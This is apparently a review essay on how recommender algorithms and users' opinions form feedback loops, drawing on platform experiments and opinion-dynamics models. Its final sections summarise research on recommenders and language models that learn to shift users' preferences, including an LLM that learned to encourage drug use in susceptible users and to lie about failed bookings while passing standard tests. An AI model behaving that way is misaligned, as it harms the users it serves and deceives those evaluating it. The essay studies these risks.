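The clearest effect on hostility between parties comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 US election. *Science* published the study in 2025. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven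 days, it moved these posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another's. Each group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with three or more years of change across the United States. That comparison may overstate the effects, because the national change has lasted, while the final survey took place only the day after the experiment. While scrolling, people also felt angrier and sadder if they saw more hostile posts, and less so if they saw fewer, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions.

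Comparing the two groups gives a rough check of whether the response is proportional to the change in exposure. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls and the second saw 23% more, yet the effects were about the same size. If the response were proportional and the first estimate were exact, the second group should have cooled by only about half a degree. That is within the second group's confidence interval, so the results are consistent with a straight line, but also with a curve that is steeper above normal exposure than below it. The treatments also differed in kind, since the added posts all matched the user's own politics. An experiment would need several doses of the same treatment to show the shape of the curve.

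An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests why this experiment may have found an effect when the Facebook experiments didn't. Changing people's exposure to different ideologies seems to do little, while changing their exposure to animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warns against generalizing from the heated phase of an election campaign and from users whose feeds were already full of politics. Another researcher, quoted by the science journalist Simon Makin, notes that the effect might fade or compound over time. That depends on whether the loop's gain is small or close to 1, which a ten-day experiment can't determine.

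### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on hysteresis. In the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it and switching it off for people who had.

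Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching it off had almost no effect, with an estimated shift of 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction. Neither switch changed party identification or hostility between parties.

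Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, roughly three times the standard error of the sum. This check is needed because one estimate can be significant and the other not without the two being clearly different.

The asymmetry also rules out the simplest model, a linear feedback loop, provided the two groups of users respond alike. In a linear loop, a constant push adds the same amount from any starting point, so switching it on for seven weeks and switching it off for seven weeks would have equal and opposite effects. This holds regardless of the loop's gain or how long people had used the algorithm before.

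Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, while people who switched away from it didn't stop following such accounts. The chronological feed also shows posts from the accounts a person follows. Among people who let a browser extension record their feeds, those who had newly switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. Anyone who switched back would therefore still see posts from accounts they had followed while using the algorithm.

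This is plausible, since following an account takes one click and people need a reason to unfollow it. But it's probably only part of the explanation. By the study's classification, about one in ten users of the algorithmic feed followed any conservative account. Lasting follows can't directly explain why the views of the other nine in ten didn't change when the algorithm was off. Those follows may still account for much of the average effect if it was concentrated in a minority of users, and the results seem to come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats.

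### Is that hysteresis?

To demonstrate hysteresis, an experiment must switch the algorithm on for a group of people, measure the shift, then switch it off for the same people and measure what remains. No group in this experiment went through both steps. The people who switched the algorithm off had been on the algorithmic feed all along, while those who switched it on had at some point chosen to avoid it and were older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the samples to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that differences in personality, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

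Seven weeks is also too short to distinguish a permanent effect from one that fades slowly. If people gradually dropped the accounts they no longer enjoyed, so that half of the effect faded in a year, 91% would remain after seven weeks. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would shrink by 0.01, about half the standard error of the switch-off estimate.

An effect could be permanent without a tipping point. If every week on the algorithm adds a few accounts that people never drop, the lasting change grows smoothly with exposure. Models that produce hysteresis through a fold make the stronger prediction that the shift stays small up to some level of exposure and then becomes large. Testing this would take many levels of exposure, and this experiment had two.

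The result changes how to read the Facebook and Instagram experiments, in which researchers switched the algorithm off and found no effect, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. The Facebook and Instagram researchers might have found an effect if they had also been able to switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it.

### What a few weeks can measure

Platforms have two feedback loops running at the same time. In the first, a user clicks, the system adjusts that user's feed, and the new feed affects what the user clicks next. This loop can repeat many times in a few weeks. The second involves the whole population. Users influence their friends, creators make more of what does well, and the platform trains its model on everyone's behaviour.

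Changing the feeds of a few thousand people in an experiment barely affects the second loop. Friends outside the experiment post what they would have posted anyway, creators face the same audience, and the shared model learns mainly from other people's clicks. The experiment therefore measures the direct effect of the change but not the feedback that would follow if the platform made the same change for everyone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the chronological-feed experiment, noting that a ranking algorithm can also shape attitudes by changing what users produce.

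How much this matters depends on the gain. Suppose a lasting change to the feed shifts opinions by 0.05 standard deviations in one pass through the loop.

| Loop gain | After 1 pass | After 7 passes | After 52 passes | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The three loops are indistinguishable after one pass. In the long run, the effect at a gain of 0.95 is ten times as large as at 0.5, although neither loop has a tipping point. If a pass through the personal loop takes about a week, a seven-week trial might be long enough to distinguish the three gains. A pass through the loop that involves creators and retraining may take longer than seven weeks, and most of that loop is outside the experiment.

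So a small first effect limits the long-run effect only if we assume a gain, and limits the gain only if we assume a long-run effect. For instance, if an experiment rules out a first effect above 0.03 standard deviations, the long-run effect can reach a full standard deviation only if the gain is at least 0.97. This calculation assumes that the response stays linear and that the participants resemble everyone else. The experiment is strong evidence against large long-run effects only if we have other reasons to rule out a gain that high.

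A population may also respond weakly because it crossed a threshold long ago. In the saturating loop from the beginning, with g at 1.5, opinions settle at 0.86 or −0.86, where the curve is nearly flat and the local gain is only 0.39. A small push has less effect there than in a loop with g at 0.5, which never came near the threshold. Null results are therefore evidence that users aren't close to a tipping point, but they can't show which side of it users are on.

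### The case for a low-gain loop

A sceptic could reply that all this is special pleading. If a loop had a low gain, experiments on different platforms would repeatedly find small effects that level off early and fade after the treatment ends, and the literature fits that description fairly well. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the personal loop had months to amplify any difference, but no difference in attitudes appeared. On X, the effects on party identification and hostility between parties were within 0.01 standard deviations of zero in both directions.

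The links in the loop also look weak. For the loop to amplify anything, opinions have to affect choices, choices have to affect the feed, and the feed has to affect opinions. The feedback's contribution is roughly the product of these three effects, so one weak link is enough to make it small. In the YouTube-style experiments, the feed's effect on opinions was barely detectable. The effect of opinions on choices was also modest, with people choosing videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance.

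Liu and colleagues review a study of how choices affect the feed, which used automated accounts with the viewing histories of real users. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon "forgot" the history. This is damping, whereas in the personalized voter model of De Marzo and colleagues, the system retains every click. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, as saying that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do.

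On this account, people's own choices explain most of what they watch. Other studies in the same review found that many views of political videos begin with a link from another site, and that extremist channels are watched largely by people who already subscribe to them. If the algorithm mostly serves tastes people already have, any feedback loop between recommendations and tastes is too weak to be much of a concern.

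This is the more natural reading of the evidence on party identification and general hostility over a few weeks, but it is weaker for slower processes. Choices and algorithms aren't independent causes, because the experiment on X shows that an algorithm can change whom people choose to follow. Somebody who studied those users later would see them reading accounts they had picked themselves, even though the algorithm had influenced those choices. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019, so recent studies may describe a platform that had already lowered its gain.

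Weak feedback can also matter if opinions fade slowly. Suppose 97% of a shift in opinion would last from one week to the next without the feed, and the feed restores another 2%. No ordinary trial would detect that 2%, but it raises the gain from 0.97 to 0.99 and triples the long-run effect of a constant push. If only half of a shift lasted from week to week, the same 2% would increase the long-run effect by about 4%. The sceptic's case therefore depends on how quickly opinions revert, and most of these experiments didn't follow people long enough after the treatment to measure this.

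### Fitting opinion models to platform data

Another approach is to fit a model to platform data and check which side of a threshold the fitted parameters are on. Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2025), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, did this with Twitter data on the Brexit referendum (7,589 users) and on vaccine debates in Italy (14,315 users). Their simulated users write new posts or repost old ones. Followers who receive a post move their opinions towards or away from it by a fixed step, and may then unfollow the person who shared it.

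Oliveira and colleagues adjusted the share of new posts, the rule that decides who receives a post, the size of the opinion step and the number of rounds until the simulated reposting chains closely matched the real ones in their range of sizes, except for the largest chains. They didn't fit the simulated opinions, which started out evenly spread but ended up in two groups. On a measure of two-peakedness where values above 0.56 count as polarized, the simulated opinions scored 0.89 for Brexit and 0.62 for vaccines. Real opinions in the vaccine data had scored between 0.60 and 0.67, so the model reproduced that level of polarization without being fitted to it.

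The vaccine result is less striking than it sounds, because an even spread of opinions already scores 0.56. The fitted step size is also hard to believe. In the vaccine simulation, one post moves a follower's opinion by 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a week of reranked posts on X moved people's feelings by about 2 degrees out of 100. Large steps can stand in for many rounds, and Oliveira and colleagues note that it isn't easy to match a round to a period of real time. Without a time scale, we can't calculate a weekly gain from the fit to compare with the experiments.

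Better data on opinions would help. Starnini and colleagues point out that large behavioural datasets often give only indirect or biased information about what people think. For example, people may repost a message because they agree with it, out of habit, or to mock it.

### Why two peaks aren't enough

A two-peaked distribution of opinions can result from slow sorting as well as from crossing a threshold into polarization. For example, two equally large groups might each have opinions that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the groups' averages start out equal and move apart by 0.1 a year, the combined distribution has one peak for the first 20 years and two after that, even though the process never changes. The distribution can also change without anyone changing their mind, for example if moderates stop posting.

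To tell a tipping point from sorting, researchers would have to track the same people over time and record their opinions, their feeds and whom they follow. Past the threshold, small differences between people near neutral grow, because the gain there is above 1. But in the sorting example, two people in the same group don't move apart, however close to neutral they are.

An experiment could measure the gain of the personal loop more directly by changing some users' feeds for one week, restoring them, and surveying everyone for several more weeks. If the effect is 0.05 standard deviations when the treatment ends, then four weeks later about 0.041 would remain with a weekly gain of 0.95, and about 0.003 with a gain of 0.5. Detecting the larger remainder 80% of the time would require about 19,000 people in a simple comparison of two equal groups. The Facebook experiments were large enough for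 this, but the experiments on X had far fewer participants. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger feed changes would show whether the effect grows in proportion to the change or rises steeply over some range.

Measuring the feedback loop that runs through other users, creators and the trained model requires randomizing whole communities. The MusicLab experiment did this on a small scale, with songs by unknown artists. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes how the site ranked songs by earlier downloads and how a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings. Randomizing individual listeners within a single setting would have missed this variation, because everyone would have seen the same early winners.

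An equivalent experiment for a feed would divide a platform into many communities with few links between them, train a separate model for each, and start some with the algorithm on and others with it off. After a year or more, researchers would give all the communities the same settings. If the communities then became alike, there would be one stable outcome. If they stayed different for much longer than opinions normally take to fade, that would be evidence of two. Only a platform could run this experiment, and the number of communities would matter more than the number of users.

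## Which parameters act as gain and which as damping?

Nobody has measured the loop gain of a real platform, but the models are fairly consistent about what would raise or lower it. Most of their parameters act either as gain, helping a disturbance persist as it passes around the loop, or as damping, pulling opinions, interests and predictions back.

| Parameter | What it stands for | Role | What happens at the threshold | Model |
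|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence strength, controversialness | How hard one contact can push another, and how much a mild opinion counts | Gain | Neutral opinions become unstable and people grow more extreme | Baumann and colleagues |
| Attention | How closely people follow a topic, for instance as an election approaches | Gain | A neutral group forms opinions | Bizyaeva and colleagues |
| Mutual trust | How far people lean towards their contacts' views | Gain for agreement | A neutral group takes one side together | Bizyaeva and colleagues |
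| Weight of personalized content | Share of a person's updates that come from their own feed | Gain for differences between people | A large enough population stays divided | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Sensitivity of the data | How much people's behaviour changes when the model changes | Gain | Retraining may stop settling | Perdomo and colleagues |
| Weight of prejudice | Pull of a fixed initial opinion | Damping | One of the reader's two possible outcomes disappears | Rossi and colleagues |
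| Resistance | Pull back towards neutral | Damping | The group stays neutral | Bizyaeva and colleagues |
| Strong convexity of the loss | How steeply the training loss rises away from its lowest point | Damping | Retraining always settles | Perdomo and colleagues |
| Fresh items | How quickly new content arrives | Damping, if the system caps repeat showings | If items arrive too slowly, no cap can hold | Jiang and colleagues |
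| People who do not respond | Share of the data that the model doesn't influence | Damping | Retraining always settles | Lee and Zrnic |

### Influences multiply

In the work of Baumann, Bizyaeva, Perdomo and their colleagues, each threshold is the point where a product of influences equals a restoring force. For Perdomo and colleagues, though, the ratio of the two is only an upper limit on the gain.

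Small increases in several parameters therefore multiply. Suppose the ratio in Baumann and colleagues' model is 0.7. If influence strength rises by 10%, the ratio rises to 0.77, and the group's response to a small constant push grows by 30%. If controversialness, average activity and the number of people each person contacts also rise by 10% each, the ratio reaches 1.02 and neutral opinions become unstable. A platform that tested the four changes separately would find a modest effect each time and would not detect the threshold.

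In this model, the same arithmetic means a platform can offset a doubling of controversialness by halving the number of people each person contacts, even though it can't make the topic itself less controversial.

Other thresholds don't have this form. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, bias and homophily add up instead of multiplying. The personalized voter model has no restoring force to divide by, and its outcome depends on which reaches a certain size first, a shared lean or individual differences.

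Such a ratio would also be hard to calculate for a real platform. Bizyaeva and colleagues accept that attention may be impossible to measure in social and political settings, and suggest giving everyone the same value with some random variation. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) note that researchers don't know how often platforms retrain their recommenders.

### Parameters that change roles

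Exploration acts as damping in the single-reader model. In the DeepMind model, a little noise sped up runaway interest, and only a lot slowed it. Pedreschi and colleagues summarize the DeepMind results as showing that randomness and a larger pool of items slow degeneration, which leaves out the cases where each sped it up.

The reader's memory affects only speed in the single-reader model, but in the personalized voter model a lasting split depends on the platform's memory. Larger populations split more easily in the personalized voter model but less easily in Sîrbu and colleagues' simulations. In Baumann and colleagues' threshold, population size cancels out, and only the number of contacts per person matters.

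The same gain can also make users' opinions converge or diverge, depending on whether they share a feed. Suppose the gain is 1.1 and two users start with opinions of 0.3 and −0.1. If both get the same feed, and each round sets both opinions to 1.1 times their average, both are at 0.26 after ten rounds. If each user instead gets a private feed that multiplies their own opinion by 1.1 each round, they are at 0.78 and −0.26.

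A more influential platform makes people more alike in Wu and colleagues' model but divides them in the personalized voter model. The difference in what the platform reflects helps to explain this. In Wu and colleagues' model, it reflects opinions that conversation has already blended, while in the voter model each signal follows one person's history.

### Corrections that overshoot

Engineers call a loop that counteracts disturbances negative feedback. Such a loop can still be unstable, as Pagan, Baumann and colleagues point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023). If a platform's feeds lean 10 points to one side and the platform corrects them by 21 points, they will lean 11 points to the other side, and the next correction, made in the same proportion, will be larger.

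*Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Kumar and Yao, 2026) analyses this problem in a group of people. In each round, everyone moves their opinion towards the average of all the others. The reactivity rate sets how far they move, so at 0.5 they close half of the gap and at 1 they adopt the average. Each round multiplies a small disagreement by 1 minus the reactivity rate, with a small adjustment for population size.

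| Adjusted reactivity | Multiplier | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −50% | 25% | −12.5% | 0.1% |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | −110% | 121% | −133% | 259% |

A minus sign means that people who were above the average are now below it, and vice versa. At 1.5, people overshoot by less than the original error, so the group agrees just as quickly as at 0.5. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error and consensus breaks down. Mathematicians call this a flip bifurcation, in which a resting point loses its stability and, here, a steady alternation between two states replaces it.

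The swings don't grow forever, because Kumar and Yao include a cubic term that weakens the reaction as disagreement increases. With this term at strength 1 and an adjusted reactivity of 2.1, two equal camps end up swapping sides every round, with everyone 0.22 away from the average of the others. The swings are tiny just above the threshold and grow continuously as the adjusted reactivity increases.

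However, once people are more than 1 unit from the average of the others, the cubic term outweighs the pull towards that average and drives them further away. Below the threshold, the group therefore reaches consensus only if it starts with moderate disagreement.

Population size hardly matters in this model except in very small groups. The critical reactivity rate is 1 for two people, 1.8 for ten and 1.998 for a thousand. The threshold is low for two people because they both move at once. At a rate of 1, each adopts the other's opinion, so they swap opinions forever. If they took turns, they would agree after one move at that rate, and the critical rate would be 2. In a large group, the average of the others hardly moves, so consensus breaks down only when each person's correction overshoots by more than the original error.

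A gentle correction can also cause swings if it comes late. Cathcart and colleagues add a counterforce to their decision-maker that takes about ten times as long to build up as an opinion does. When attention is high enough, the decision-maker can therefore repeatedly form and lose an opinion.

### What damping costs in engagement

Some engineers want to build damping into recommenders. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* examines what can go wrong if the platform's objective gives damping too little weight. The objective rewards recommendations that line up with users' opinions and penalizes extreme opinions and strong recommendations, among other things. The paper derives a condition on the weights of these terms under which the best policy does not let opinions grow without limit.

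The simplest case is one user whose prejudice is neutral. If the penalty on extreme opinions has a weight of 4 and the penalty on strong recommendations has a weight of 1, the condition requires the weight of engagement to be below 4. Just below that value, the best policy is to recommend content close to the user's current opinion x, and that opinion then gradually moves towards neutral.

At exactly 4, recommending content twice as extreme as the user's opinion gives the platform a net penalty of zero, because the engagement reward of 8x² cancels the two penalties of 4x² each. Any policy that brings the opinion back to neutral has a positive net penalty, so a tiny change in the platform's objective has switched the best policy from letting the opinion fade to driving it outwards. If the user's anchor has a strength of 0.5, the opinion then grows by about 65% per unit of time.

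The model does not bound opinions or recommendations, so on a real scale the growth would presumably stop at an extreme. Adding a penalty for recommending content far from the user's current opinion gives little protection, because in this example even a very heavy penalty raises the limit on the engagement weight from 4 to at most 5.

*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) presents a recommender that tries to reduce polarization when clicks are the only data it receives while running. It estimates users' opinions from their clicks, learns how a recommendation to one user affects the others, and adjusts its recommendations in small steps to better balance clicks with moderate opinions. It was tested on 15 simulated users whose opinions follow a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

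When Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave polarization more weight, it fell with little loss of engagement. But this result depended on what the users liked. Seven of the 15 preferred content close to their own opinion, even if it was moderate, while the other eight clicked most on extreme content from their own side. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect a larger loss of engagement if all users are like those eight. The reader in the single-reader model also clicks this way, and there halving the distortion can eliminate most of what a platform gains from personalization.

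The recommender that took the network into account had a polarization cost about 9.3% lower and engagement about 1.3% higher than a version that treated each user separately. The polarization cost counts only opinions more than 0.5 from neutral.

The design also needs training data before it starts, from 500 trials of 100 rounds each, in which users get random recommendations and then report their opinions. The proof that it settles requires steps small enough to avoid overshooting, and the limit on their size gets tighter as recommendations have more influence on opinions.

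A simpler approach is to add diversity to the recommendations. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) illustrates this with users whose opinions range from 0 to 1 and move slightly towards whatever they see. The platform recommends content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, but with probability ε it recommends content at a random position instead. In the paper's simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, a higher ε reduced both polarization and engagement.

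If each recommendation has only a small effect, the two camps' long-run averages at ε = 0.2 are about 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. The gap between them is 20% smaller, and engagement is 18% lower. The gap shrinks linearly as ε increases and closes only when the feed is fully random. Users in this example have no prejudice, so exploration can't remove one of the two outcomes as it does in the single-reader model.

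Random content is an inefficient way to add diversity because much of it doesn't interest the user. De Pasquale and colleagues recommend setting a minimum exposure for each viewpoint and then choosing the most relevant items that satisfy it. For example, a user might get an article from the other side about a subject they already follow. The chosen items are on average at least as relevant as a random selection that meets the same minimum, because the system could always choose that random selection.

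They also argue that diversity may eventually make up for lost engagement by keeping users satisfied and creators on the platform. Their 30-step example can't test this, since nobody in it leaves. The example also assumes that people engage only with content they agree with. They acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content because it makes them angry. In that case, showing users opposing views might reduce engagement less, but it might not moderate anyone's opinions.

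### Several loops on one platform

So far, "the loop" has mostly meant that recommendations change opinions, which change clicks. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five loops according to what a decision changes. They simulate each one on a platform that decides which of its 1,000 users, divided into two groups, to show a particular item.

| Loop | What a recommendation changes | Result in the simulation |
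|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stays on the platform | The less interested group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | Users' actual interests | Interests move to opposite extremes |
| Feature | The click record used to estimate interests | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappears |
| Model | Which users' reactions enter the training data | Predictions improve quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
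| Outcome | Whether users click, but not their interests | Predictions end up about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Only the individual loop changes what people want, but the other loops can look similar in a platform's data. In the sampling loop, uninterested users leave, so average interest rises without anyone changing their mind. The feature loop is harmless here, and even useful, because new clicks correct an old error.

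A remedy for one loop may not affect another. Data from people who don't respond to the model can help retraining settle, but it doesn't stop users from leaving when they rarely get anything relevant. In predictive policing, the remedy has to target the data. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which police go where the system predicts the most crime, find more crime there because they are present, and feed those reports back into the system. The researchers' correction makes the system less likely to send officers back to a district as reports from it accumulate, which damps the model loop without changing how people behave.

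Pagan and colleagues simulated the five loops one at a time, so their results don't show what happens when several act together. If two loops affect the same opinion, their contributions can add up. Suppose half of a shift in opinion would last from one week to the next without any feed. A loop through the user's own clicks preserves another 0.3 of the shift, and so does a loop through the shared model. With either loop alone, the gain is 0.8 and the opinion settles at five times the weekly push, but with both loops the gain is 1.1 and the opinion doesn't settle.

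## Does an optimizer that plans ahead raise the loop gain?

Most recommenders in the models so far are myopic, meaning they count only the immediate result. They choose what a user is most likely to click on now, and any change in the user is a side effect. If a platform instead rewards its system for engagement over weeks or months, changing the user can become part of the best strategy, because some users are easier to please than others.

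In the single-reader model, planning further ahead can change where the reader's opinion settles. The reader with a prejudice of 0.30 has settled at −0.10 and gets 95% minus articles. A recommender that models how this opinion changes could switch to 95% plus articles. The expected click rate would fall from 54.5% to 45.5% on the first article, then rise to 53.6%, 59.3% and 63.2% on the next three. The switch lowers expected clicks by about 0.05 over three articles but raises them by about 0.04 over four. A recommender that maximizes expected clicks over three articles therefore leaves the reader at −0.10, while one that does so over four moves the reader to 0.50.

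Here, planning leaves the reader with one possible outcome instead of two, and the side is determined by the recommender's goal of getting clicks rather than by chance. Planning doesn't raise the loop gain at the remaining outcome. Near 0.50, a disturbance still shrinks to 70% of its size each round.

The gain does affect whether influencing people pays. Suppose a push costs c clicks now and moves an opinion by an amount that is worth v extra clicks in the next round. The shift then shrinks by the loop gain g each round, and the recommender gives each further round of delay a weight w between 0 and 1. The push is worth

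v·w / (1 − w·g)

With v = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the push is never worthwhile at g = 0.5, because its value can't exceed 0.2 clicks, which is less than c. At g = 0.9, it is worthwhile once w is above about 0.91. A myopic recommender has w = 0 and gains nothing from the push at any g. Planning is therefore most likely to matter where shifts in opinion already last a long time.

### Early experiments on incentives

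*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system can learn to change its surroundings for later benefit even if its training objective covers only the present. The paper distinguishes whether an incentive exists from whether an algorithm can act on it. A news recommender would predict clicks more accurately if unpredictable readers left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. But an algorithm that learns only from the current click can't detect this benefit, so the incentive stays hidden.

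Krueger and colleagues tested this in a game where a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. The objective covered only the current round, so the program should have defected, and under ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation then often became dominant, because copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores when they were compared. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

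In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, seeing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training changed interests more than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive to influence users. The 60% figure is where the two methods' curves cross, so it isn't a tipping point in users' behaviour.

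Rotating the copies between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but didn't work well in the recommender.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender that plans ahead using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Their algorithm recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, to one of five simulated users. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users click more on articles from their own side.

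With left-wing users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for the next quarter and left-wing articles for the remaining half. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist, whom the algorithm couldn't polarize, got suitable articles.

This strategy needs a long planning horizon. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. Click rates can't exceed 75% in the simulation, so each later left-wing article can gain at most 0.35 clicks over the initial rate. Showing seven right-wing articles loses 2.1 clicks, which the optimizer can more than make up for only if it then shows more than six left-wing articles.

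Even then, tampering earned little more than a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds, then stuck to whichever source had done best so far. The algorithm still learned the polarizing strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so a small advantage seems to be enough to lead it there.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders on the same simulated users. These users gradually adopted preferences that the available content would satisfy. Users with some preferences made more predictable choices, which allowed more engagement. The researchers scored the chosen content by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained penalized versions of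 the recommenders that had to do well on all three scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning raised engagement by 31%, but with content that had no value to users under their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this, but engagement fell 30% below the unpenalized planner's and 8% below the myopic system's. The 30% drop is more than the "slight expense" Carroll and colleagues describe. They also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property.

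Of the two simulated planners, only Kasirzadeh and Evans's raised the loop gain for disagreement. It moved users in a direction that depended on which side they were already on, so it enlarged the differences between them. Carroll and colleagues' planner acted as a push, driving everyone towards the same region of preferences and making users more alike.

### Harm without a long horizon

A system can learn to exploit people without planning far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations lasted only one or two steps. In therapy-like conversations, the main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it. When only 2% of users were susceptible,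 the model learned to recognize them from cues in their background and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity then gave the same scores as before training.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training set, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

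Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are harmless. All the users were simulated, as in the three earlier experiments.

### What platforms have deployed since

Platforms have since moved towards optimizing over longer periods, though mostly indirectly. According to *RecoMind* (2025), switching an existing recommender to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, add that return visits are hard to train on because the data are sparse, arrive late and can't easily be traced to one recommendation. Their employer, the image-sharing platform Pinterest, therefore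 rewards its recommender for behaviour within a session that predicts return visits, such as saving images.

In tests on the home feed, each of three kinds of reward increased the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.1% to 0.5%. One of them gave extra weight to items a user engaged with that were unlike any of their established interests. With that reward, the share of weekly users active in two or more areas rose by 0.18%, so a longer-run objective doesn't have to narrow what people look at.

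Generative recommenders, which directly produce codes for suitable items, are also in large-scale use. In a one-week test on two versions of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, the system in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) increased time in the app by 0.54% on one and 1.24% on the other when a reward model selected among its outputs. Its successor in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), trained on user feedback, also increased engagement, but views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) gave such videos their own component and quota on the app Kwai in Brazil. Time in the app rose by 0.37% and the measure for new videos by 2.09%, which suggests that a stronger recommender can increase engagement without displacing new videos.

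These tests compare engagement under two systems. They don't show what users would have come to like without either system, so they can't be used to estimate the loop gain.

A field experiment by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, comes closer because it followed a whole cycle of exposure, response and retraining. To reduce late-night use, a short-video platform boosted videos in which celebrities told users to get some sleep. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

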